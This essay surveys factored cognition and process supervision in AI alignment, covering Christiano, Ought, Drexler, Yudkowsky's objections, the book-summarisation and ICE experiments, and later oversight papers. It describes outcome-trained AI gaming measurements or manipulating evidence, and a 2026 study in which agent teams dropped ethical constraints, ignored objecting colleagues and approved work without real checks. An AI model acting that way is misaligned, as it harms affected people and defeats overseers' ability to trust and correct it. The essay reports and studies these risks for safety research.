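Process supervision means judging or training a system on its steps, while outcome supervision uses only its final results. The difference matters most when results are slow. Christiano's example in the interview is an AI that writes emails for its user. The user can rate each email before it is sent, which takes foresight, or wait for the reply, or look back after three years and ask whether the emails helped build a lasting friendship. Waiting gives the user more evidence, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to manipulate that evidence. Foresight may also fail with an infrastructure bill, because it is very hard for a person to tell which of two bills is better.

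Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) develops this into a general argument for process supervision. Outcome data is hard or impossible to collect for multi-decade forecasts, public policy and AI alignment research, but plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. AI trained on outcomes will therefore improve fastest at the latter tasks, unless people can break the long tasks into short steps that they can demonstrate and judge.

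Ought's example of such a reduction is deciding whether to take iron supplements. A person can first settle what benefit they hope for, then search for studies. For each study, they check whether the participants were similar to them, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is low. They then discard the studies that fail these checks and summarise the rest. Somebody can judge each step on the same day, without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

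Ought also expects any system trained on outcomes to learn eventually to game the measurement. A sufficiently capable system will tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to raise its score. A component that people built and judged for its own small job has no overall score to raise. Ought calls this "safety by construction" and compares it to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. The comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because engineers can test a telescope's parts on the ground. A step in a thirty-year forecast often has no such test record, and a person may approve a step that looks sound but isn't.

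Developers also have a strong incentive to abandon process supervision. Ought concedes that a developer who starts with a clear division of work can almost always raise a given score by training all the components together on it, but the components then lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusted all the components jointly to earn reward, so this component need not represent the game in a way people can interpret. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already displaced more structured ones. Ought would still be satisfied if most systems consisted largely of steps that people understand, and developers used outcomes only for small adjustments.

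*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a direct comparison between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers in mathematical word problems. Feedback on steps made the models' reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but it required more labelling by people.

### Messages in plain language

The calls in a call tree pass text to one another, so a person can read everything that passes between them. A single model can also write out its reasoning, but Reppert and colleagues point out that nobody can verify that the model needed this reasoning to reach its answer. With separate calls, one can write the reasoning and another can answer from it. If the second call has no other information that would let it solve the task, the text must have contributed to the answer. Whether the words carry their ordinary meaning has to be tested separately.

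Each call still runs a neural network whose internal workings are mostly unreadable, and Ought hoped to keep these unreadable parts small. It considers the greatest danger to be models with extensive knowledge that can remain hidden from people, comparable to whole new branches of science. A model is less able to develop such knowledge if it spends only a short time on one narrow question and can pass on only a readable message. Ought sees this approach as complementing research on reading the insides of networks, because dividing the work better reduces how much depends on that research.

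### What has to be true

Christiano and Ought do not set out their premises in one list, but the whole case appears to need these:

1. The first workers do no harmful optimisation.
2. People, or models that imitate them, can divide important tasks into steps that a person can judge.
3. In every round, a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy.
4. Combining the answers introduces no harmful optimisation.
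5. Training a new model on the combined answers introduces none either.
6. The messages mean what they appear to mean.
7. The method is cheap and capable enough for developers to choose it over outcome training.

A pipeline that keeps all its calls explicit, as Ought preferred, does not depend on the fifth premise, because no new model replaces the tree. But it needs reliable messages, and it must spend time and compute on every call. Christiano's loop instead trains a distilled model, which is fast, but its safety depends on how good the overseer was during training and on what the model learned from the overseer's answers.

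*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines the second premise. Its example is assessing whether a new AI agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. One sub-task is to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is to that question. Experts may disagree even though the sub-task is small, and a wrong judgment could invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. According to the paper, existing oversight methods assume that one person can judge each sub-task clearly and correctly. The paper proposes a weaker condition, that each sub-task be easier to judge correctly than the main task. Decomposition would then be useful but not sufficient, because the judgments may share the same uncertainties, which makes them hard to combine into one conclusion.

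### Drexler's version: bounded roles and human choice

In *Role Architectures* (2023), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different kind of bureaucracy. Its workers can be capable language models, and they may be told what the project is for. The models take on bounded roles. Some propose plans, and others evaluate and explain them. People choose among the plans, and other models carry out the chosen plan or revise it as results come in. Drexler points out that large human projects have always divided work in roughly this way.

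Each task is an episode in which the model starts from the same state, receives designated inputs, can take only certain actions, and learns nothing from the task. The system can still take on long-term projects, because writing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. Some work requires memory between episodes, such as building up a library of engineering designs. For this, Drexler wants records that people can interpret and audit, though he concedes that such records may reduce what the system can do.

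He designs for models that usually do approximately what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes, rather than assuming that they are reliably aligned. So no single proposal, evaluation or action should have high stakes, and people should carry out plans in small increments that they can review and reverse. Models in opposing roles, such as proposer and critic, can check each other's work.

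Drexler also explains why anyone would divide the work if one model can do everything. One model can fill all the roles, often just by changing the prompt, and each extra check uses computing time, whereas a human organisation would have to pay a salary. He thinks the success of general systems over structured ones is a lesson about how to build and train models, with little bearing on how to organise their work. This addresses only part of Ought's worry, since a developer could still train all the roles together on the final result. Ought placed Drexler's earlier proposal for a network of AI services halfway between process and outcomes because each service had a clear role but developers trained it on results.

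Drexler's scheme relies less than Christiano's on dividing thought into tiny pieces and more on people's ability to choose between whole plans. If the plans are too complex for people to understand even with AI explanations, their choice offers little protection.

### Three demonstrations, 2018 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues used toy problems to test whether the training loop can work when nobody supplies correct answers. X learns from a system that consists largely of X, so its early mistakes could have reinforced themselves. The hand-written algorithm H prevented this by improving on X's guesses. In one problem, the task was to find distances in a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. To choose the first step of a route, H took a suggestion from X and an alternative, which was either a second suggestion from X or a random neighbouring point. H checked that both were neighbours,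 used X to judge which was closer to the destination, and kept that one. Slightly better distance estimates thus led to better first steps, which improved the next estimates.

The problems started with 8 points and grew whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. Training took about twice as much computation per question as training on known answers.

Three years later, an OpenAI team that Christiano helped to manage brought people into the process. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ordinary code cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage in a fifth to a tenth of its length. The code then joined these summaries for the model to summarise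 again, and this repeated until one summary remained. For context, each call also received earlier summaries from the same level.

People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of summaries it had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which was either a passage or a set of shorter summaries, so they did not have to read the book. Judging summaries against whole books would have cost over 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

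For the final evaluation, however, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The books were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. The best model got a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. Some human summaries scored no higher, but on average they were much better. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. One version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* moves from the brutality of politics to a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, and then to policy in the Middle East.

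Readers rated summaries of whole books well below summaries of individual parts, because errors from every level ended up in the final text. Someone who saw only the ratings of the steps would have overestimated the system, and it took people who knew the books to find this out. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a character asks for another's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. A supervisor who saw only the same passage could easily have approved the summary.

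Training on all levels of the tree was no better than training on one small part of it, a single summary of summaries and the 10 to 13 passages beneath it. The final model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the previous one. A 100,000-word novel now fits into one call to GPT-5, so there is little technical reason left to cut up books. But a person still needs many hours to read the novel, so cutting it up is still useful for supervision. Later researchers gave human evaluators critiques written by models. These helped people find flaws in summaries and code, according to the review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, although the models sometimes invented flaws.

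In the book experiment, a fixed rule divided the task, whereas Reppert and colleagues at Ought had people design the divisions. They used the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python library that Ought released in September 2022. ICE records the prompt, reply and intermediate values of every call in a program, even if there are thousands, and displays the calls as a tree that a developer can open branch by branch. The developer can also list all calls of one kind and see which text the program inserted into each prompt.

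Reppert and colleagues used ICE in a cycle they call iterated decomposition. They started with a simple program, compared its answers with correct ones, traced each failure to the call that caused it, and divided that call's task further or rewrote its prompt. Most of their questions concerned medical trials: whether a trial used a placebo (a dummy treatment), what the placebo was, which experiments and treatment groups a paper described, and how well participants kept to the treatment. They then tried the methods from the last task on QASPER, a collection of questions about language-processing papers. The starting program picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it.

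| Task | Answers tested | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments were there? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which treatment groups were there? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants adhere? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The records made failures easy to locate. In 80% of its errors on adherence, the starting program wrongly claimed that the paper did not mention the subject. In all 51 of these cases, the program had picked a paragraph that lacked the answer, so the researchers knew they had to improve the search first.

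The records also helped the researchers correct their own ideas. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, the program followed the researchers' own way of reading a paper. It listed the treatment groups, described each one, and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. As a second method, it asked the same question of every paragraph and combined the answers. Because each step was visible in ICE, the researchers could see that nearly all of the improvement came from the second method. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, and so gave no clear answer.

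The gains are weaker evidence for decomposition. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on the first task, though only 10% on describing the placebo. The increase from 25% to 65% on that second task amounts to 8 more correct answers out of 20. Some of the improvement on other tasks came from adding worked examples to the prompts, which doesn't require dividing the work. Most importantly, the developers always had the correct answers and used them to improve the process, while the case for process supervision concerns tasks whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

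Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually take over designing decompositions and diagnosing errors, but that people could still, in principle, understand how each task was done. They also predicted that without better tools, outcome training would "eventually crush process supervision" in performance.

### Oversight and recursion since 2025

None of the three demonstrations had people divide up a task whose answer they could not check. Recent work on oversight mostly avoids that problem by dividing up the checking and letting the AI system do the task in its own way. *FormalJudge* (2026) checks the record of what an AI agent did. A language model translates the user's instructions into precise logical requirements and breaks the record into atomic facts. A solver, a conventional program for logical problems, then proves whether the facts meet the requirements. The proof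 does not depend on a model's judgment, but the result can still be wrong if the model supplied the wrong facts or requirements.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the judging among experts when a question goes beyond any one expert's knowledge. An expert who cannot identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one, as a heart specialist might rule out heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis. Suppose each question has K options and the experts rule out a wrong one at random. A system with accuracy A will choose the ruled-out option in a share q = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1) of cases, which gives

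A = 1 − (K − 1) × q.

If a system chooses the ruled-out option 5% of the time on questions with five options, its accuracy is about 80%, an estimate that requires no correct answers. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate changes the accuracy estimate by four points, so the paper also combines many judgments that rule out an option with a few ordinary correct answers.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes using the 2021 method for AI systems that summarise the opinions of thousands of citizens. The task would be divided until each part was small enough for a person to check reliably. The proposal has not yet been tested.

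Several recent projects train models to divide their own work, but they report gains in capability, not in human oversight. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded runs of a related 480-billion-parameter model to teach it when to hand part of a task to another call. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on chains of four tasks, where solving each task revealed the next. By default, the model worked through all four in one growing text. After further training, it solved one task and passed the rest to a new call with an empty context.

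*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) addresses a problem that Christiano also faced, which is that the sub-tasks a model invents for itself come with no correct answers. The researchers trained one model to divide a task, solve the parts, and write the criteria for judging them. This raised scores by an average of 5.4 and 13.1 points in two text-based test environments, and the researchers attribute the gains mainly to the model learning to write good criteria. Whereas a person sets the standard for a good answer in Christiano's loop, here the model that does the work also learns to set the standard for each part, and only the final result is checked from outside.

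## The case against from understanding: a whole that none of its parts understands

Christiano's plan depends on safe workers combining into a safe whole. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that a worker can apply its good intentions only to what it understands, while the whole may come to understand things that no worker does. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real but disputed how hard they would be to overcome and whether any rival approach avoided them.

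### Searle's room turned round

Searle argued that because the man in the room understands no Chinese, the system doesn't either. Yudkowsky rejects this inference because something can be true of every part of a system but false of the whole. By the same reasoning, he argues, a bureaucracy can do harm even if everyone in it means well.

The analogy between the two properties is weak evidence by itself, but Yudkowsky also explains why we should expect good intentions in particular to get lost. A decent person refuses to help with a poisoning if they recognize it as one, but will probably answer if asked only how much of a certain powder dissolves in a cup of tea. In Yudkowsky's own example, good people operate the elements of a Turing machine and may write a different symbol whenever they think it right. This freedom doesn't help them, because none of them can tell what the symbols are for.

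No worker in a call tree sees both the goal and the means of reaching it. The top worker is given the task but sees only a few finished answers, and the workers below do most of the reasoning without being told its purpose. A harmful method could be noticed only if it were visible in those few answers, or in a sub-question that looked bad by itself.

Christiano did not contest any of this. He wrote that even aligned workers can together carry out a harmful search, and "then we're back to square one". Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example in which nobody intends harm. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of workers proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, not knowing why, does this by counting each view three times. Zhu says it is an open question how to make aligned agents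 more capable without introducing this kind of behaviour.

### Could such workers invent Hessian-free optimisation?

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that Christiano's kind of system could not do. Yudkowsky's answer starts with copies of one intelligent agent that knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy runs for a day, long enough to learn algebra, and then stops for good. He asks how a system of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains a neural network using the curvature of its error (how quickly the slope changes in each direction) without writing out the Hessian, the full table of curvatures. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table would have a trillion entries.

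He chose Hessian-free optimisation because it is hard to explain with a metaphor. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but no everyday comparison explains Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone who doesn't know calculus to use it in a design. Even if one existed, such a person would be very unlikely to think of it, and no worker in the example reaches calculus before its day ends.

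One way the workers could succeed is by following rules that simulate a computer running a program cleverer than they are. Such rules exist, because Yang, Srebro and Li proved that a call tree can carry out any computation. Yudkowsky excludes this solution because the workers' good character would then have no effect. He compares them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. So either some worker can grasp the key idea within a day, which limits the ideas the tree can produce, or the tree's safety depends on a program that none of the workers understands.

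Christiano first replied by proposing a different experiment, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. In the discussion below the document, he argued more fully that an idea does not have to fit in one person's head. People can distribute anything they can write down formally. One worker can be responsible for condition A and another for condition B, while others reason about "the theory that satisfies both" without holding either condition in full. On this view, a mathematician's intuition is a fast way to reach conclusions that formal steps would reach slowly.

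This explains well how a tree could use Hessian-free optimisation, but somebody still has to think of the method. Christiano's fallback for creative insight was search, in which the tree generates a great many proposals and evaluates them. He acknowledged that a powerful search may turn up a proposal that fools the evaluators, which is the harmful optimisation he wanted to keep out. His remedy was careful evaluation, with much more work put into it than into the search, and he hoped that workers could divide the evaluation too. Likewise, if the tree finds a theory by mechanical calculation and the theory predicts well, other workers would have to examine whether it merely predicts or contains something that pursues goals of its own.

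The time each worker has may matter more than the total. Zhu thought that 100,000 scientists working a week each, one after another, could probably match one scientist working for a year. A newcomer might need a day or two to absorb the earlier findings and could spend the rest of the week adding to them. But Zhu doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their time adds up to some 40,000 working weeks. Nobody could take in the state of the problem in ten minutes, and the scientists would become "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understood. Ought's thought experiment gave each worker fifteen minutes, which is much closer to ten minutes than to a week.

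Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split a task like this one into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, he told a reader who asked about them that the work was making reasonable progress on easier questions but had gone much more slowly than he had hoped.

### Imitations and what they cost

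Yudkowsky liked one part of the scheme, which is that a model that imitated a decent person exactly would be decent too, without anyone having to define or reward decency. A model that learns to maximise people's approval might not be decent. His doubts are about what exact imitation would require.

He argues that imitating someone is harder than outdoing them. A Go program could beat Shūsaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, by playing well. To pass for Shūsaku with a scholar of his games, it would have to play at his level and in his style. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a model that imitated people perfectly, even under the strange conditions of an enormous bureaucracy, would have to be more capable than those people. Somebody would have to build and control this dangerous model before the first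 round of a scheme meant to make such models safe.

A less exact imitation needs a less powerful model, but whether to trust it depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that was identical except for being five IQ points duller, but not one that merely passed for human, because that copy might have any bad trait that people cannot detect.

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors of human behaviour, so that at least one would be honest, and checking them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky tentatively estimated that eliminating a single bad predictor might take 14 million samples, each a person thinking for a day. Christiano believed that a small, fixed number of samples would be enough. But by then he had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons, and preferred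 to verify models or make their workings transparent.

He also agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and he did not rely on it. His imitations could "mess up all over the place" as long as they did no harmful optimisation. He wanted a less capable model to make the system less useful but no more dangerous. His approach therefore depends heavily on two other techniques, one for overseeing a model and one for making it reliable in the worst case. Christiano wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either technique was impossible.

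### X and only X

Both techniques are meant to solve a problem that Yudkowsky calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose X is solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run a program on a thousand scrambled cubes, count the moves, and train a model to write better versions. But a program that passes every test on cubes might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Developers have no simple way to score whether a program does X and nothing else, because the possible side effects are endless. A careless team can train only on how well the program does X, but a careful team has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky guessed that difficulties of this general kind would add two years to a careful team's work.

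Christiano described the cause slightly differently. Training for X selects only for X, but it is liable to produce an agent that is trying to achieve Y and whose actions serve both. In his solution, a stronger overseer first checks the agent's actions for harmful side effects. Developers then search for situations in which the agent would be especially likely to do harm, try to prove that it won't, or try to understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't. Each new overseer has to come from an earlier round of amplification, so an unnoticed failure in one round weakens the check in all later rounds.

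The problem is less severe for small answers, which is one of the better arguments for a tree of explicit calls. When a worker multiplies 300 by 5,019 and returns 1,505,700, a reader can check that the number is right and that the answer contains nothing else. A thousand-line program has far more room for extra content. But something harmful could still be spread over many short answers that each look innocent, and a model distilled from the tree again gives large answers in a single step.

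### The missing premise

The example of good people operating a Turing machine shows that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. It does not prove that alignment is always lost, and Yudkowsky didn't say it did. He asked for a narrower assumption that is true and could support Christiano's scheme, and wrote that he did not know which one Christiano had in mind.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities and a rule that whoever has the first two also gets the third. For instance, if one worker knows a building's alarm code and another knows when the guards change, together they have what a burglar needs. The paper correctly concludes that better components cannot fix this, but a check on the combination could, and the theorem does not rule one out.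 The theorem is about what agents can do, not what they intend.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the order in which agents speak has a large effect on the outcome, even when all of them are told to follow the same standards. The paper attributes this to the shared conversation, through which each agent influences the next. Workers in a call tree mostly lack a shared conversation, so the finding applies less to them.

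Christiano offered several candidates for the missing premise over the years. His original one was that combining the workers' answers introduces no harmful optimisation. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this premise, but the premise provides no test of whether a particular tree satisfies it. A reader objected that harmful pressures exist even among ordinary people, whose employees and agents often serve their own interests. Christiano replied that he had been stating a goal. He listed pressures he was still struggling with: the workers may need to run their own searches to stay competitive, some ideas may spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, and a worker may occasionally start to pursue a harmful end.

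Another candidate is corrigibility, which in Zhu's FAQ means roughly that an agent tries to help, doubts whether it is succeeding, and asks when it isn't sure. Zhu concedes that if each assistant simply passes a task to the next, the assistant a hundred layers down will have a distorted idea of what the operator wants. Corrigible assistants would notice their uncertainty and check with the level above. Christiano based his hope on two intuitions, that corrigibility has a simple core which a model can learn, and that a somewhat corrigible agent wants to become more so. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole programme if either were false.

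Yudkowsky agreed that the core was probably simple, but he did not expect training on human judgments to find it. He compared a permanently deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 is a prime number and keeps believing it while it learns everything else. Such a mind may be possible, but most of what it learns works against the belief. Chinese-room bureaucracies add another difficulty, because a worker asks for guidance only if something seems doubtful, and nothing about a clean algebra problem does.

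The most direct candidate answer to Yudkowsky came later, in *Towards formalizing universality*. Christiano calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He argues that the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the unlimited tree of people, has this property. If it does, no single worker needs to understand Hessian-free optimisation. A worker can ask whether some part of the tree is using it for harm, and the tree as a whole is informed enough to answer.

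That is the right kind of premise, since it requires understanding that the parts can call on rather than understanding in each part. But nobody has established that HCH has this property, and whether it does is nearly the same question as whether large teams of people can carry out any reasoning that works. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that good workers do not guarantee a good whole, but it does not refute Christiano's scheme, which remains unproved.

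### The exchange of 2022

Four years later, both sides had language models to examine. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a post of 12 June 2022, Soares and Bensinger defended the older arguments of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wrote that they too expected GPT-3 to give acceptable answers to simple ethical word problems, and that nobody at the institute had considered this the difficult part. Christiano partly agreed in the comments, but thought some of Yudkowsky's earlier statements had aged badly, including the statement that it would be "a pretty huge ask" to imitate people so well that the imitations stayed good even inside a Chinese Room Bureaucracy.

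Christiano wrote that progress in language modelling had made this view look much worse than it did in 2018. He expected inexact imitations of people to do useful work while broadly sharing people's common sense about what one ought to do. He thought they would probably keep these qualities when many of them worked together in a bureaucracy, though he called this unclear. This might well happen before any model was powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end. Once models could do that, he too would worry greatly about X and only X.

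Nate Soares thought the 2018 view did not look much worse yet. A weak model's good behavior told him little about how a stronger successor would behave, just as chimpanzees having children does not mean that a more intelligent descendant will try to have as many as possible. He guessed that the real disagreement was about splitting up work. Some mathematical problems require understanding deep enough to produce a new insight. He doubted that anyone could divide this work among individually harmless reasoners without making the whole dangerous, though he saw little evidence either way.

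Christiano complained that nothing seemed able to count against such a view until it was too late, but Soares named some tests. He doubted that an AI that wasn't yet close to doing the core work of a programmer could find a bug that depends on the subtle behaviour of a large program. He would also be surprised if tools like Copilot, which at the time suggested code as programmers typed, improved smoothly until they could program complex projects like Twitter with no human help.

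### Decent models in teams

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a rough test of Christiano's guess about bureaucracies in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, compared single copies of Claude Opus 4.1 with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Ten tasks asked a simulated consultancy for a proposal, and each drew on a case in which a US agency had acted against a company. For example, one client wanted to increase a regional bank's profits, a task based on Countrywide Financial, which had increased its own profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a news recommender and a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening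 reaction to infection.

The consultancy teams served the business goals better than single agents did, but they followed the ethical principles less closely, scoring 0.48 lower on an ethics scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. When people rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72.

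The transcripts show how it happened. Managers divided each task, and workers tended to drop any constraint the manager had not written into their part. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as web search or financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics. Agents working alone saw the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. In the teams, agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers on the software team often approved others' work after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

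This is a mild form of Yudkowsky's mechanism. The workers' principles had no effect on what they did not see, but they could have understood the harm, since a single copy of the same model recognised it. A designer might therefore prevent much of it by telling every worker the project's purpose and limits, though this would give up some of the self-containment that the factored cognition hypothesis requires. Adding reviewers was not enough to solve the problem. These agents also had more contact with one another than workers in a call tree, who cannot send emails.

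Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5. The ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by about the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. The teams' advantage on the consultancy's business goals also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low on ethics, and there was no general gap. So Christiano's guess seems about right for some models on some tasks, but a developer can't assume it holds for a new model.

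It is also hard to tell whether such failures come from the combination or were already present in the parts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but notes that none of the studies it cites establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. A model that applies a principle only when its prompt mentions it arguably has a fault of its own, which doesn't show when the model does a whole task alone.

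### Soares's forecast in late 2026

AI now does much more than suggest code to a person who is typing. In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, agents turned a written list of requirements into a working program of four to six main files. As of late 2026, hobbyists also use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs. Large software projects still need people to direct them, so the full automation Soares had in mind has not arrived. But writing a whole program from a description is much closer to his example than anything Copilot could do in 2022, which counts against his expectations for language models.

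It is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's doubt that hard insights can be split. His doubt was about workers who are individually too weak to be dangerous, and the models that write whole programs are not weak. A current model already knows what Hessian-free optimisation is, so a team of such models using it would not meet his challenge, which was to reach it with workers who run out of time before they get past algebra. A coding agent can also read large parts of a program and work on it for hours, while a worker in a call tree sees one prompt.

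It is also unclear whether progress in programming came from stronger models or better division of work, because both changed at the same time. Teams of agents have become common, but each agent also runs on a far stronger model than the ones behind Copilot in 2022. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same problems and computing time, once with the problems whole and once with them split among workers that each see only their own piece. To answer Yudkowsky, the test would also need workers too weak to understand the solution by themselves.

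## The case against from organisation: good divisions of work are hard to find

Yudkowsky doubted that workers who see so little could produce a difficult idea. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had worked at several start-ups, objected that people are bad at dividing up problems. He argued that companies and government agencies do it poorly even when their members are capable and mean well. The workers in Christiano's scheme imitate people, so Wentworth expected a tree of them to fail in the same ways. He presented his essay as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions and said his considered views were usually kinder. In the discussion that followed, he defended most of the essay and conceded a few points.

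### Boundaries that fit the problem

Wentworth's central idea is that interfaces are scarce. In an earlier essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, he defines an interface as any method or tool that translates between two structures, such as what a person wants and how a machine works. His first example is a fridge the design writer Don Norman once owned. It had one control for the freezer and one for the fresh-food compartment, so Norman expected each to set one temperature. But the fridge had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either changed both temperatures.

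A call tree that gave each compartment to a separate worker would have the same problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that the fridge produces 10 units of cold air and sends 60% to the freezer, so the freezer gets 6 and the fresh food 4. The owner wants 7 for the freezer and 4 for the food. The freezer worker raises the total to 11.67, so the freezer gets 7 but the food gets 4.67. The food worker then changes the shares to bring the food back to 4, and the freezer ends up with 7.67. The two would reach the right values if they could keep adjusting, but workers who answer once and remember nothing can't. The work divides cleanly only if somebody who knows how the fridge works asks one worker for the total (7 + 4 = 11) and another for the freezer's share (7 ÷ 11).

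People who divide work also have to describe the pieces to one another. Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer insisted that this would push everything else down. They argued for half an hour because the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down. They at least noticed the misunderstanding, but a worker in a call tree gets one written question and may answer a different one without anybody noticing.

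Wentworth's evidence for scarcity is mainly high pay. Lawyers, accountants and programmers earn a lot by translating what clients want into terms a complicated system accepts. Another of his essays, *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, makes the same argument about managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers. High pay suggests demand exceeds supply, but it doesn't show why. A reader of that essay suggested that coordinating may pay well because it is risky, or because it takes trust, credentials, money and legal rights that few people have. Copies of a model need hardly any of these to work with one another.

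Some of his examples of failure without bad intent also have little to do with software. During the US invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, the army's radios did not work with the marines' radios, so an officer who needed the other service had to find a pay phone. Software doesn't have this problem, because a program can pass text between any two calls. His example of a car dealership carries over better. The marketing staff advertise particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when customers ring up about them. To prevent this, somebody has to realise that the salespeople need a list of the advertised cars.

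Judging the answers is difficult too. A person without expertise often can't tell good work from sloppy work, or identify an adviser who can, because both take the same knowledge. Wentworth concluded that the top worker cannot solve this problem by delegating. The workers below also can't correct a top-level question that fails to express what the top worker wants.

A defender of HCH replied that the top worker could forward a hard question, undivided and unchanged, to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches and criticise one another's work. Workers could look up the original question whenever theirs seemed unclear, and over 99% of the tree's work could be checking. This would be inefficient, but efficiency was never a goal of HCH.

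Wentworth answered that the person at the top would still have to know which checks to ask for. If the tree overlooks a crucial question, only someone who already knows the question could notice by watching it run. The defender thought that a hand-picked team with a few weeks and access to HCH would probably think of whatever was needed, but admitted that nobody could say more than "probably". The defender also conceded that the case is harder to make for Christiano's training loop, which can't use such elaborate structures.

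### Why assembly lines are not enough

Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and assembly lines prove it. But a strategy for aligning AI has to get through every problem on its way, and he thinks it fails if people cannot divide even one of them without missing something crucial. Suppose the strategy involves 200 sub-problems, and for each one there is an independent 99% chance that people find a good division. The chance that they succeed with all of them is

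0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

This requirement is somewhat too strict, because a tree that gets stuck may be able to try another route. With five independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works is about 51%. But real routes would share many of their hard parts, and the workers would have to notice which routes had failed.

A reader who had designed hardware in teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and develop overlapping knowledge of the whole. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, or finding out that the customer needs something slightly different. A worker who sees only the laser question can't propose either. The reader thought that replacing the ten people with a hundred who each have a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

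Another commenter objected that companies do gain from dividing work, since nearly all start-ups that sell for over $100 million have more than a hundred employees. Wentworth suspected that success leads to hiring more often than the other way round. Instagram, for example, had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, a hundred people could outdo one person by letting their best member do the hard part, whereas the factored cognition hypothesis requires that nobody does a large part. The commenter came to see that large companies are also a biased sample, because a company has little reason to hire many people for work it can't divide.

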